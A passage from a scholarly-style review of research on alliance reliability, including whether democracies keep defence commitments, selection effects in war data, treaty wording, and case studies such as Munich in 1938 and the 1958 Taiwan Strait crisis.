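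France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938 fits the election model in some respects. France had signed its treaty with Czechoslovakia in 1925 and had gone through more than two dozen governments by the time Hitler threatened to attack. The Munich agreement also appeared popular with voters. Prime Minister Édouard Daladier flew home after signing it expecting a hostile crowd and found a cheering one, and the Chamber of Deputies endorsed his policy by 535 votes to 75.

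But Leeds's findings explain the case at least as well. In 1925 the peace treaty still limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, without tanks or aircraft. By 1938 Germany had rearmed and was fortifying its border with France, so keeping the promise had become far more dangerous, and would have been for a French dictator too.

Elections played no part in the British case. At Munich, Neville Chamberlain's government said it would join in guaranteeing what was left of Czechoslovakia. German troops marched into Prague less than six months later, on 15 March 1939. Chamberlain, still prime minister, told the House of Commons that Slovakia had declared independence the day before and that the state Britain had proposed to guarantee no longer existed.

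The Soviet Union, an autocracy, had also promised in a 1935 treaty to help Czechoslovakia, but only if France acted first. France did not, so the Soviet Union did not break the treaty by doing nothing.

### Counting who fought

Both sides expect democratic alliances to last, so how long alliances last cannot settle the dispute. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore returned to Sabrosky's 1980 question of whether allies fight. Using Correlates of War data for 1816 to 1992, they assembled 480 cases in which a state with a defence pact went to war, counting each partner as a separate case. Autocratic partners intervened in 16.3 per cent of their cases and democratic partners in 6 per cent. Democratic partners were also less likely to intervene in a regression that controlled for other characteristics.

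About one autocratic ally in six fought, compared with about one democratic ally in seventeen. Even the higher figure is well below the 23 and 27 per cent in the 1980 studies. It also has the same weakness as those figures, because Correlates of War data do not show whether a particular war triggered the pact.

NATO shows how much that omission could matter. The treaty covers attacks in Europe and North America and on Atlantic islands north of the Tropic of Cancer. The United States had fourteen NATO allies when it fought in Vietnam, and none sent troops to fight. Britain also had fourteen when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, and none fought. Counted partner by partner, the two wars produce 28 cases of an ally staying out. Most of those allies were democracies, and none broke the treaty.

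Some of the autocracies that fought for allies after 1945 had made their promises only shortly before the war. Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt on 30 May 1967 and joined Egypt's war against Israel six days later. That counts as a promise kept, but it is poor evidence about promises that must be kept years later.

NATO also shows why the 480 cases contain less information than 480 independent cases would. Suppose that 150 of the partners were democracies. If every case were independent, the gap between 6 and 16.3 per cent would be about 3.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. But if the cases came in groups of ten that always acted alike, they would contain about as much information as 48 independent cases. The gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors, which chance produces quite often.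 Real allies fall somewhere between these extremes, since NATO's members did not always act alike, but they watched one another and interpreted the same treaty.

Gartzke and Gleditsch also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in one direction only. On a one-tailed test, a result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is 1.64 standard errors from zero in that direction. The usual two-tailed test requires 1.96, so a result of 1.8 would be significant only on the one-tailed test. Researchers can defend a one-tailed test if a difference in the other direction is impossible or would not interest anyone. Leeds had just published a difference in the other direction, so Gartzke and Gleditsch should have used a two-tailed test.

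### The same wars, with the treaties read

Gartzke and Gleditsch report that Leeds reran the analysis using ATOP, which addresses the objection about treaty obligations. In the 273 cases where a promise came due, the odds that a democracy would break it were about 2.5 times the odds for other states. Leeds's own study of 1816 to 1944 had taken the same approach to treaties and found the opposite, so the objection cannot fully explain Gartzke and Gleditsch's result.

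Leeds herself had already found the reversal in *You Can Count on Me?*, a paper she and Jennifer Gigliotti-Labay presented at the American Political Science Association's 2003 meeting. In their data for 1816 to 1991, democracies had kept 34 per cent of their promises and other states 57 per cent. They never published the paper, and Storm, who couldn't find a copy, relied on Gartzke and Gleditsch's account of it. The percentages imply an odds ratio for breaking a promise of (66/34) ÷ (43/57), or about 2.6. That is so close to the figure in the rerun that both probably rest on much the same cases.

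But when Leeds and Gigliotti-Labay controlled for other characteristics, the difference between democracies and other states was no longer statistically significant. The data could not separate an effect of democracy from the effects of other traits the democracies shared, so this result does not show that the two groups were equally reliable.

Storm puts the paper's overall rate of kept promises at 52 per cent and infers that allies kept fewer of their promises after 1945. If that rate applies to the 273 cases in the rerun, allies kept about 142 promises. Leeds's 143 cases from before 1945, three quarters of them kept, account for about 107 of these. That leaves about 35 promises kept out of 130 in the later period, or roughly 27 per cent.

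A fall that large can reverse a comparison if democracies made more of their promises in the later period. The following figures are invented.

| Promises kept | Democracies | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| From 1945 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Whole period | 28 of 60 (47%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

In this table, democracies keep their promises more often than other states in each period but less often overall, because two thirds of their promises fall in the period when hardly any state kept its promises. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The reversal in the real data may have a different cause, and democracies may have become less reliable after 1945. A comparison that pools the two periods cannot distinguish between these explanations.

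The poor record after 1945 may come from very few events. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a 2025 paper by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, finds lower reliability after the Second World War, especially among alliances with many members, and traces the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. When a large alliance stays out of one war, a dataset that counts each ally separately records many failures, and democracies belonged to several of the largest alliances after 1945.

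The later decades still deserve more weight in judging an American promise, since the earlier ones contain almost no American cases. If democracies became less reliable once the typical democratic ally was a superpower with commitments on several continents, the later record is more relevant to a state with a large lead in AI, though it is also much harder to interpret.

### The attacks that never came

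All these counts include only wars that happened, so selection effects distort them whichever dataset they use. Smith (1996), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, starts from the fact that a third country's intervention changes who is likely to win. Governments prefer wars they expect to win, so what they think the third country will do affects whether they fight at all.

The election model gives an extreme example. C attacks only when it can see that A's new leader will not help B. Among the democracies, 45 alliances hold and are never tested, while 30 fail and C attacks in every case. A researcher who looked only at wars would find none involving the autocracies' alliances and would record a fulfilment rate of zero for the democracies, although 60 per cent of their promises would have been kept.

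Openness, which Lipson thought made democracies trustworthy, could in this way make their record look worse than it should. Suppose that a democracy and an autocracy would each defend 80 of their 100 allies. Aggressors can follow the democracy's debates, so they attack ten of the allies it would abandon, and it keeps none of those ten promises. They cannot read the autocracy's intentions, so they attack ten of its allies more or less at random, and it keeps about eight of its promises. The two states are equally reliable. This might account for some of the gap that Gartzke and Gleditsch found, though aggressors often misjudge democracies too. In 1990, for example, Saddam Hussein did not expect the United States to fight for Kuwait.

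Selection can also make democracies look more reliable than they are, if they avoid promising help to states in dangerous regions. Nobody can tell from theory alone which distortion is larger.

Gartzke and Gleditsch tried to correct for selection by jointly modeling how a case enters the sample and what the ally then does, and their conclusion stayed the same. Such models usually need a factor that affects the first step but not the second. The distance between an aggressor and its target might serve, if it influences whether a war starts but not whether a third country joins. Such factors are rare in the study of alliances, since most things that tempt an aggressor also matter to the ally. Without one, the correction depends on assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed. Chiba and colleagues later avoided this requirement by using a different two-part model, but they were studying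 how governments write treaties, where there is no unobserved outcome to estimate.

The tests also don't show which part of the theory is right. Gartzke and Gleditsch say that democracy has virtues and vices in an ally, and they compare types of regime to measure the net effect. A democracy that abandoned an ally under the leader who had signed the treaty would therefore count in favour of their result. Chamberlain's Britain would have been such a case in 1939 if Czechoslovakia had fought. But their election model makes a narrower prediction, that promises fail when a new leader wants something different from the old one. To test it, researchers needed to know when each country's leaders changed and whose support the new ones relied on.

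## 2007–2015: Leadership change, treaty wording and the price of a broken alliance

Leaders change far more often than allies call on one another in war, so a new leader's effect should be easier to see in whether the country abandons its alliances in peacetime. Gaubatz, Reed and Bennett had measured when alliances ended but not how. In *Premature Alliance Termination* (2006), a manuscript published in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun worked out how each alliance ended.

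### Breach, expiry and renegotiation

Leeds and Savun studied 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed from 1816 to 1989, and left out pure non-aggression pacts.

| How the alliance ended | Alliances | Average length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 |
| A member violated it or abandoned it early | 105 | 8.8 |
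| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 | 14.3 |
| It was still running, or its obligations continued in a new treaty | 44 | not calculated |

Alliances that ended in a breach had lasted longer on average than alliances that ran their full course, so measuring reliability by duration would have ranked the broken alliances above the kept ones.

Some alliance endings were hard to classify. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Leeds and Savun counted Germany as breaking its alliance with Austria, but they coded Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy as ending because Austria could no longer conduct a foreign policy. Under their rules, a revolution ends an alliance only if the new government says so. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the Russian government took over the Soviet Union's treaties, and those alliances continued.

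Leeds and Savun then estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately. If two allies replaced their treaty after ten years, the estimate for breaches counts their alliance as ten years without a breach. Leeds and Savun report that the risk of a breach was 55 per cent lower when the members were democracies. Since they counted each alliance as having 0, 1 or 2 democratic members, their coefficient implies a 55 per cent reduction for each democratic member, or about 79 per cent for two.

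This seems to support the monadic claim, that democracies are more reliable towards everyone, better than Gaubatz's results did. Only 7 per cent of the alliances joined two democracies, while 29 per cent paired a democracy with a non-democracy, so the estimate depends heavily on these mixed alliances. But the method assumes that the first democratic member makes as much difference as the second, so it cannot show that mixed alliances were less likely to be broken. Leeds and Savun also did not record which member broke an alliance, because former allies usually blame each other.

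Changes since the signing mattered at least as much as democracy. A change in either member's political institutions raised the risk of a breach by about three quarters. A shift of more than 10 per cent in either member's share of world power made the risk about two and a half times as high. An alliance with one democratic member and such a power shift ran a slightly higher risk (0.455 × 2.54 ≈ 1.16) than an alliance between two non-democracies whose power had not changed. A shift of 10 per cent is small, and most long alliances probably go through one.

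The terms of the treaty also mattered. The risk of a breach was 62 per cent lower when the treaty also covered other matters, such as trade or territory, because a state that broke it would lose those benefits as well. Treaties with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation, but no less likely to end in a breach. Formal ratification had no significant effect on breaches, which counts against the view that democracies make themselves reliable by putting promises through their legislatures. However, every agreement in the sample was in writing, so this result compares ratified treaties with documents such as exchanges of diplomatic notes, and does not cover spoken assurances like Baker's in 1990.

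### New leaders with new supporters

Leeds and Savun tested changes of institutions, not of leaders. A change of leader may mean very little if the new leader depends on the same supporters, as Harold Macmillan did when he succeeded Anthony Eden as British prime minister in 1957. Labour's victory in 1964, however, brought in a prime minister who depended on different people. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016), in *Change in Source of Leader Support*, draw this distinction for every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018.

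In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader had different supporters from the previous one. They found no such effect in democracies.

Iran fits the first half of this finding. In November 1979 the revolutionaries who had overthrown the Shah cancelled the defence agreement he had signed with the United States in 1959. Spain illustrates the second half, although NATO is not a bilateral alliance and so lies outside the study. A centre-right government took Spain into NATO in May 1982. The Socialists opposed this and won the election that October, but their leader, Felipe González, later campaigned to stay in and won a referendum on it in 1986.

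Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the comparison from alliances to voting in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Leaders with new supporters tended to change policy in all four areas. This tendency was weaker in democracies for alliances, votes and sanctions, but democracies also changed course on trade. Mattes (2023), in *Book Talk*, an interview about the book, observes that trade deals have clear winners and losers at home, while voters follow UN votes much less closely. That may explain why trade was different.

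One of the two reasons Mattes gives for the stability of democracies is that legislatures, officials and courts can block or slow a change in policy. Donald Trump railed against NATO during his first term but never left it, and she attributes this partly to Congress's overwhelming votes in support of NATO. In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte announced a move away from the United States and towards China that never fully happened, partly because the bureaucracy was so used to the American alliance.

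Her other reason is that democratic leaders need many supporters, so a leader and a successor are likely to share some. Suppose supporters are drawn at random from the population. If each leader needs 5 per cent, only one in twenty of the first leader's supporters will also back the second. If each needs 50 per cent, half will. But real voters do not choose at random, and in a sharply divided country with two parties, each leader can win half the vote with almost no supporters in common. This source of stability then disappears.

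Mattes shares this worry. She says that a polarized electorate may have no voters in the middle to pull leaders towards moderate policies, and that a new government may reverse policies just because the other side adopted them. A democracy that also weakens its courts and legislature loses the other source of stability. Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, *New Rice book*, quotes Leeds as saying that Brexit and Trump's changes to foreign policy may prove to be exceptions. The data end in 2018, which is too early to show whether she is right.

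### Ending a treaty and refusing to fight

These findings count against Gartzke and Gleditsch's election model, in which democratic promises fail because voters elect a leader who wants something different. Such leaders do come to power in democracies, but their arrival endangered alliances only in non-democracies. Either successors in democracies differ less from their predecessors than the model assumes, or something stops them from acting on the difference.

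The test is not quite fair to the model, however, because in the model nobody cancels a treaty. The new leader leaves it in place and abandons the ally only after an attack. This makes sense for an unwilling ally, because a defence pact demands little in peacetime and may deter attackers even if the leader does not intend to fight. A leader who cancelled it would suffer political damage at once to avoid a war that might never come.

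A state can also refuse to fight without ending the alliance. Kenya had a defence pact with Ethiopia but took no active part when Somalia and Ethiopia went to war in 1977. Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed the pact afterwards, so Leeds and Savun count it as continuing. Under Gartzke and Gleditsch's main count, Kenya would be an ally that stayed out.

The record of major powers suggests that the two kinds of reliability don't always go together. In her study of wartime promises, Leeds found that major powers broke theirs more often than minor ones. But Leeds and Savun found that the risk of ending in a breach was 59 per cent lower for alliances between a major and a minor power than for other alliances. They had expected this because a major power often gets something else in return for protection, such as support on other issues. It gets that support throughout peacetime, but has to provide the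 protection only if war comes.

Democracies could also be better than other states at keeping treaties alive but worse at fighting under them. Gartzke and Gleditsch suggested this in 2004, and neither the 2009 study nor its extension rules it out. But their explanation has lost a good deal of support, because leaders who did not care about their predecessors' promises would presumably cancel some alliances too.

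### Promising less

Democracies may also look different because they sign different treaties. Chiba and colleagues reason that if democratic leaders suffer more for breaking a promise, they will be more careful about what they promise. They tested this on 536 alliances signed between 1815 and 2003. With other characteristics held at their averages, an alliance with no democratic members had a 20 per cent chance of promising only consultation. The chance was 35 per cent if half the members were democracies and 55 per cent if all were. The pattern held when they excluded Cold War alliances, and also when they excluded alliances involving the United States.

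Democracies were also less likely to form defence pacts, and they attached more conditions to the ones they did form, such as requiring that the ally had not provoked the attack. In the simplest model, about 42 per cent of defence pacts between non-democracies had such conditions, compared with 59 per cent of pacts between democracies. This result is less secure than the one on consultation. The evidence was weaker when the researchers asked only whether a pact had any democratic member.

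Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, found a reason for democracies to choose firmer commitments instead. A government that favours an alliance may fear that its successors will not, and a defence pact binds them more tightly than a promise to consult. Using ATOP data for 1945 to 2003, she found that democratic governments were more likely to choose a defence pact if their likely successors had different views of the alliance and if they expected to lose power soon, provided the commitment was not too burdensome.

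West Germany's membership in NATO fits this account. Konrad Adenauer took the country into the alliance in 1955 over the objections of the Social Democrats. They accepted membership in 1960, and Willy Brandt, their first post-war chancellor, kept West Germany in NATO after taking office in 1969.

The two studies are compatible because they concern different doubts. A leader unsure what the country's own interests will be in twenty years wants flexibility, while one who is sure of those interests but distrusts the opposition wants a promise that is hard to escape. Harrison points out that Mattes's sample contains no autocracies, so it can show how democracies try to make their promises last but not whether they succeed more often than other states.

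### What careful wording does to a fulfilment rate

Because states choose what to promise, a fulfilment rate depends on the treaty as much as on the state. Two imaginary countries, Broadland and Narrowland, each have an ally that fights 100 wars, and both join the same 60. Broadland has promised to fight in all 100, so its fulfilment rate is 60%. Narrowland has promised to fight only against one named enemy, which accounts for 50 of the wars. It joins 45 of those, a fulfilment rate of 90%, and 15 of the others without any obligation.

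Under Leeds's method, Broadland has kept 60 of 100 promises (60 per cent) and Narrowland 45 of 50 (90 per cent), although their allies got the same help. If we count only whether each country fought, both score 60 per cent. If Narrowland had promised only to consult its allies, it could have had a perfect record just by talking to them.

Chiba and colleagues use this argument to reconcile the two findings. If democracies attach more conditions to their pacts, more of their partners' wars fall outside the terms. Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis, which ignored the terms, would then count democracies as abandoning allies in wars where the treaty did not require them to fight.

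By a rough estimate, treaty wording explains at most about half the gap. Consultation pacts cannot explain any of it, since Gartzke and Gleditsch counted only defence pacts. Among defence pacts, 58 per cent of those between non-democracies are unconditional, compared with 41 per cent of those between democracies. Make the extreme assumption that allies never fought under a pact with conditions, and fought equally often under any pact without them. If autocratic partners intervened in 16.3 per cent of cases, democratic ones should then have done so in about 11 or 12 per cent, but the actual figure was 6 per cent.

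That estimate could be too low, because a treaty with many members counts once in Chiba and colleagues' data but many times in the count of who fought. NATO, whose treaty has geographical limits, is an example.

Gartzke and Gleditsch had also reported the rerun with ATOP data, in which democracies broke more of the promises that came due. Chiba and colleagues answer that the rerun used an unpublished and incomplete update of the dataset, and that the relationship disappears under Leeds's 2003 research design with the same data. Leeds is one of the three authors, so she has a stake in the answer. If they are right, their reply removes the strongest evidence that democracies violate more treaties, but it does not restore her earlier finding that democracies violate fewer.

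A high fulfilment rate is also poor evidence that treaties change what states do. Narrowland would have joined those 45 wars without a treaty. Scholars call this screening, where states sign only what already suits them, and distinguish it from constraint, where a promise makes a state do what it would otherwise avoid. Chiba and colleagues argue that the two go together, because the states that expect a promise to bind them choose their promises most carefully. A democracy's signature on an unconditional defence pact is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the same signature from a government that would lose little by breaking its word.

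### What violators lose

All these theories assume that voters and other governments penalize a broken promise. According to Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), Douglas Gibler's 2008 study of alliance formation found that states which had honoured their commitments were more likely to find allies later. Mark Crescenzi and three co-authors also found in 2012 that past violations affect a state's chance of forming new alliances, using a model that allowed the effect to fade with time.

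Italy's history shows how countries that violate alliances can lose and then recover. Italy left its German and Austrian allies in 1915 and was at war with Germany by 1916, yet Germany signed a full military alliance with it, the Pact of Steel, in May 1939. Italy made a separate peace with the Allies in 1943 and declared war on Germany that October, but it became a founding member of NATO in 1949. Mussolini had fallen by then, and the other members had strong reasons to want Italy on their side.

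Kimball and Alatassi describe Gibler's result as being about the reputations of leaders, while Chiba and colleagues describe it as being about the reputations of states. The difference matters because if other governments forgive a country once the guilty leader has gone, a democracy can easily repair its reputation at the next election. Chiba and colleagues cite the theory of Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, in which voters may benefit from a broken promise and still dismiss the leader responsible in order to regain other countries' trust. A leader who expects this has good reason to keep promises, but the dismissal does nothing for the ally already abandoned.

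In an earlier study, LeVeck and Narang found that past violations help to predict future ones only if they distinguish reliable states from unreliable ones. Almost any government with a beaten army might have asked for an armistice, as France did in 1940, so future allies had little reason to think France less trustworthy than other states.

Other states often keep dealing with violators but change the terms. Narang and LeVeck (2019) compare a state's alliances to an investment portfolio, in which a risky holding is more acceptable alongside others. They found that unreliable states were more likely to end up in alliances with several members than in bilateral ones, and that a state with an unreliable bilateral partner tended to sign more alliances with others. They cite NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe as an example, where existing members feared that the newcomers might prove unreliable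 and admitted them only after several rounds of safer candidates.

With one ally that has a 60 per cent chance of helping, a state has a 40 per cent chance of fighting alone. With three such allies deciding independently, the chance falls to 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. But if all three would stay out for the same reason, it stays at 40 per cent. Narang and LeVeck likewise argue that adding allies is a poor way to manage risk if the same shocks would make all of them default.

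Narang and LeVeck also report Mattes's finding that after a state has proved unreliable, its later allies prefer more precise obligations, links to other issues and closer military organization. This may explain an odd result in Leeds and Savun's study, where a step up in required peacetime military coordination doubled the risk of a breach. If governments demand coordination mainly from partners they distrust, those alliances will fail more often even if the coordination helps. Treaties with links to other issues were breached less often despite the same bias, which makes that result more convincing. Leeds and Savun suggested instead that ambitious plans for coordination may collapse in quarrels over carrying them out, as a Syrian and Libyan plan for complete military integration did soon after the two governments agreed on it in 1980.

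A state can lose its allies' confidence without violating any treaty. *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0* (Haynes 2026) tracked perceptions of NATO's defence promise for a year in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Canada and Russia, and in the British and German parliaments. Belief in the American commitment fell sharply in the first year of Trump's second term. Belief in the other members' commitments rose by less, and NATO as a whole lost credibility. Its members had some thirty allies to spread their risk across, but they relied on the United States for most of their military power.

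## 2018–2026: Longer data and doubts about judging allies by war

Haynes measured what people expect of America's promises to its allies. The longest record of what allies have done in war looks much worse for the United States. Read strictly, it contains no case since 1945 in which the United States kept an alliance commitment. This is odd because most American alliances have lasted for decades and many governments plan their defence around them. Storm wrote her 2023 report to explain the result.

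### Promises kept and broken from 1816 to 2003

Leeds, Long and Mitchell had found that allies kept 74.5 per cent of their promises between 1816 and 1944. In 2018, *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, by the political scientists Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, extended this record to 2003 using much the same method.

According to Storm, they counted only wars between states that killed at least 500 people in battle within a year. They treated an ally that had promised to fight as having kept its word if it contributed at least 1,000 troops to its partner's side or lost at least 100 in battle on that side.

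Allies fulfilled 50 per cent of all their commitments and 41 per cent of those in defence pacts. The rate for defence pacts after 1945 was 14 per cent. These defence-pact percentages fit 42 promises kept out of 102 in the whole period and 6 out of 43 after 1945, which would leave 36 out of 59, or 61 per cent, for the earlier years.

A few conflicts account for many of the later failures. Storm's list of cases since 1945 contains 38 violations, and 15 of them concern pacts among Arab states, mostly in wars with Israel. Three more come from 1956, when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, its own ally, and another three from 1961, when France fought Tunisia over the naval base at Bizerte. Gabon, Madagascar and other former French colonies had been independent for about a year, and the coders marked them as violators because they did not fight for France.

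Each case is a whole alliance, so one absent member can make it count as violated. Jordan fought beside Egypt in 1967 and lost the West Bank, but their pact with Iraq counts as violated, probably because the coders did not regard Iraq as having fought. The alliance between Australia, New Zealand and the United States counts as violated in the Korean War, although Australia fought. Storm traces this to the war data, which mistakenly omitted New Zealand as a participant. A later version of the data corrects the error.

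These rates cover all regimes, so they cannot show whether democracies are more reliable than other states. The individual cases since 1945 do not help much either. Among the six promises kept, the clearest example of an established democracy fighting for a weaker ally is Britain's defence of Malaysia against Indonesia between 1963 and 1966. Five of the violations are attributed to the United States, so the post-war record of democracies depends heavily on whether those five were correctly classed as violations.

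### Five American violations

Storm found ten cases since 1945 in which war reached an alliance that included the United States. She set aside five because the United States owed no help. In the Korean War, for example, the coders recorded the United States as the member under attack, so its allies owed it help. The other five cases come from four conflicts, and the coders marked all five as violations.

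| Conflict | American promise | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| First Taiwan Strait crisis, 1954–55 | Defence treaty with Taiwan | Helped Taiwan evacuate some islands; did not fight |
| Second Taiwan Strait crisis, 1958 | The same treaty | Sent weapons and a large fleet; did not fight |
| Football War, 1969 (two cases) | Rio Treaty and the charter of the Organization of American States (OAS) | Worked for a ceasefire through the OAS |
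| Bangladesh war, 1971 | 1959 agreement with Pakistan | Sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal; did not fight |

The 1954–55 case is weak because much of it happened before the treaty took effect. China began shelling the Nationalist-held island of Kinmen in September 1954. The United States and Taiwan signed their treaty that December, and it took effect on 3 March 1955. By then China had captured the Yijiangshan islands, and the American navy had helped the Nationalists evacuate the nearby Dachen islands.

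The Football War was a four-day conflict in which El Salvador invaded Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have satisfied the coders' rule, because fighting for one would have meant fighting the other. The OAS arranged a ceasefire within days, and El Salvador withdrew its army a few weeks later. The coders recorded the OAS charter as violated, even though Honduras regained its territory through the OAS.

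Storm reads the 1959 agreement as obliging the United States to defend Pakistan in 1971, but the text promised only such action "as may be mutually agreed upon" and as Congress had envisaged in a 1957 resolution. That resolution concerned attacks by countries under communist control. India did not count as a communist aggressor under either this agreement or SEATO, so the better reading is that the obligation never applied.

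That leaves 1958 as the only serious test. Storm counts 19 American defence alliances covering 71 states between 1945 and 2003, but no test in the data involves NATO or any other alliance with a European state. A fulfilment rate of zero is therefore very weak evidence of how the United States treats its allies.

The same rules also leave out America's largest efforts on behalf of other states. The United States fought for South Korea in 1950 and for Kuwait in 1991, but it had no defence treaty with either when the war began. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict since 1948 to see how far alliances had drawn the country in. He found only five possible examples in 65 years with more than 60 allies, among them Vietnam and Kosovo, and none was clear-cut. In at least seven other cases the United States backed out of a security commitment,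 restrained an ally from attacking someone else, or both.

Beckley argues that the United States usually fights alongside allies because it wants the same thing they do. It also writes loopholes into its treaties, as Chiba and colleagues had found democracies generally do. He means this to reassure Americans who fear that alliances will drag them into war, but it should reassure allies less, because it suggests that American promises have seldom led the country to make sacrifices it did not already want to make.

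### The Taiwan Strait in 1958

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan and several small islands close to the mainland, including Kinmen, about 2 kilometres from the coast, and the Matsu islands, about 16 kilometres from it. By August 1958 Chiang had stationed a third of his army on these islands, so losing them might have endangered his government.

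On 23 August, Chinese artillery opened fire on the islands with 20,000 shells and kept firing for weeks, cutting off supplies. By 6 October it had fired nearly 475,000 shells at Kinmen and killed 489 soldiers. Chinese and Nationalist ships fought when China tried to take the nearby island of Dongding, and their aircraft fought several battles in September.

Under the 1954 treaty, each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" if the other came under armed attack. The treaty did not specify what action, on what scale or how soon. On the Nationalist side, it covered Taiwan and the Pescadores, a group of islands between Taiwan and the mainland, and the two governments could add other territories by agreement. A congressional resolution of January 1955 authorized the president to protect "related positions" if he judged this necessary to defend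 Taiwan, but did not oblige him to.

Storm describes this vagueness as deliberate, since uncertainty about whether America would intervene might keep Beijing from attacking and Chiang from provoking an attack. In early September 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reduced the uncertainty by announcing that the defence of Kinmen and Matsu had become increasingly related to the defence of Taiwan.

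Coders have to decide whether China's attack triggered the treaty. Storm concludes that it did, because the shelling, the blockade and the attempt on Dongding amounted to an armed attack and American leaders believed that Taiwan's survival depended on the islands. She adds that the few legal studies of the treaty find that it bound the United States to use force. A stricter reader could answer that the treaty did not name the islands and that permission to defend them is different from a duty. On that reading, the case does not belong in the data.

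The United States did a great deal short of fighting. It gave the Nationalists heavy artillery and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, and the missiles helped Nationalist pilots shoot down some Chinese fighters. It increased the Seventh Fleet to five aircraft carriers, three cruisers, 41 destroyers and destroyer escorts, and seven submarines. American warships escorted supply convoys through international waters, with orders to fire only if fired on. When the destroyer *Hopewell* came to help a Nationalist landing ship, the Chinese torpedo boats attacking the landing ship left without shooting.

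Washington also threatened to use nuclear weapons. On 17 September it landed three nuclear-capable howitzers on Kinmen, and the secretary of the air force said publicly that American forces were ready to use nuclear weapons against the mainland. Morton Halperin, who wrote a secret history of the crisis for the RAND Corporation, concluded that President Eisenhower was fully prepared to use them.

By late September the supply crisis was over. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, on condition that the Americans stop escorting convoys. Later that month it resumed shelling, but only on odd-numbered days. Taiwan still holds the islands.

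Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's coders marked this as a violation because American forces never entered the fighting. By the same kind of rule, France kept its promise to Poland in 1939. Yet most governments would rather have the help Taiwan received, since Taiwan kept its islands and Poland was conquered within weeks.

The crisis also barely qualified as a war, which requires 500 deaths. The shelling killed 489 of the defenders on Kinmen, so the total reached 500 only because of deaths elsewhere and on the Chinese side. If American help had ended the fighting a few weeks earlier, the crisis might not have been in the data. This way of judging allies gives them no credit for support that ends a crisis before it counts as a war, and it can record them as violators when their support works more slowly.

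Storm proposes that researchers count support short of war and measure fulfilment by degrees. She would also ask whether an ally's help achieved the treaty's defensive aim. Her approach would handle 1958 well, but it would judge some allies by the outcome of the war. Britain fought for France in 1940 and lost, and it would be strange to rate that below sending missiles to Taiwan. A broader standard would also make it easier to credit governments with keeping their promises. In 1971 the carrier *Enterprise* sailed into the Bay of Bengal while Pakistan was losing half its population to the new state of Bangladesh, and a generous coder could call that support.

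As Storm accepts, the outcome in 1958 also cannot show what the United States would have done if China had kept going. The planning papers suggest that America would have fought, but planning a war is easier than fighting one, and Eisenhower did not have to decide whether to fight.

### Alliances that nobody attacked

Taiwan's treaty was unusual because it was tested. Storm counts 178 defence alliances between 1945 and 2003, of which only about 34 (19 per cent) were tested by war, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period.

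Most of the alliances were never tested by war, so their overall reliability could be very high or very low. Suppose that 5 of the 34 tested alliances held, roughly the rate that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found after 1945. If all 144 untested alliances would also have held, the true rate is 149 out of 178, or 84 per cent. If none would have, it is 5 out of 178, or 3 per cent. Gartzke and Gleditsch had tried to correct for such gaps with a selection model, but no model can estimate much from so few observed cases without strong assumptions.

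Storm thinks the true rate is probably well above the rate observed in wars, because reliable alliances deter attackers. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann raise the same possibility about their own results, quoting the strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that the most effective threat is one that nobody has to carry out. They also observe that their later cases include few major powers and many weak states, and suggest that nuclear weapons may be the reason.

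Researchers' definition of war also excludes some important tests of alliances. NATO has invoked Article 5, its promise of mutual defence, only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Al-Qaeda was not a state, so the attacks fall outside a list of wars between states. NATO sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies, and its members fought in Afghanistan for years. Britain lost 457 service personnel there and Denmark more than forty. None of this help from democracies to a democratic ally raises the measured rate at which democracies honour their alliances.

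In an unpublished paper cited by Storm, Raymond Kuo found that alliances never tested by war tend to have a larger share of democratic members than tested ones, and that their members trade with one another much more. A count of wartime promises will therefore miss democratic alliances more often than others. But Kuo's finding does not establish that the untested alliances deterred anyone; perhaps nobody wanted to attack their members.

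### Dangerous neighbourhoods

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, build on that second possibility to argue against the idea that democracies are better allies. They believe democracies look reliable because they cluster in peaceful regions, where few events tempt anyone to break a promise.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that states break 5 per cent of their alliances in peaceful regions and 40 per cent in dangerous ones, whatever their regime. Democracies have 80 of their 100 alliances in peaceful regions, while other states have 20 of their 100 there. Democracies break 4 + 8 = 12 alliances, and other states break 1 + 32 = 33. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that democracies were almost three times as reliable, even though regime makes no difference within either kind of region.

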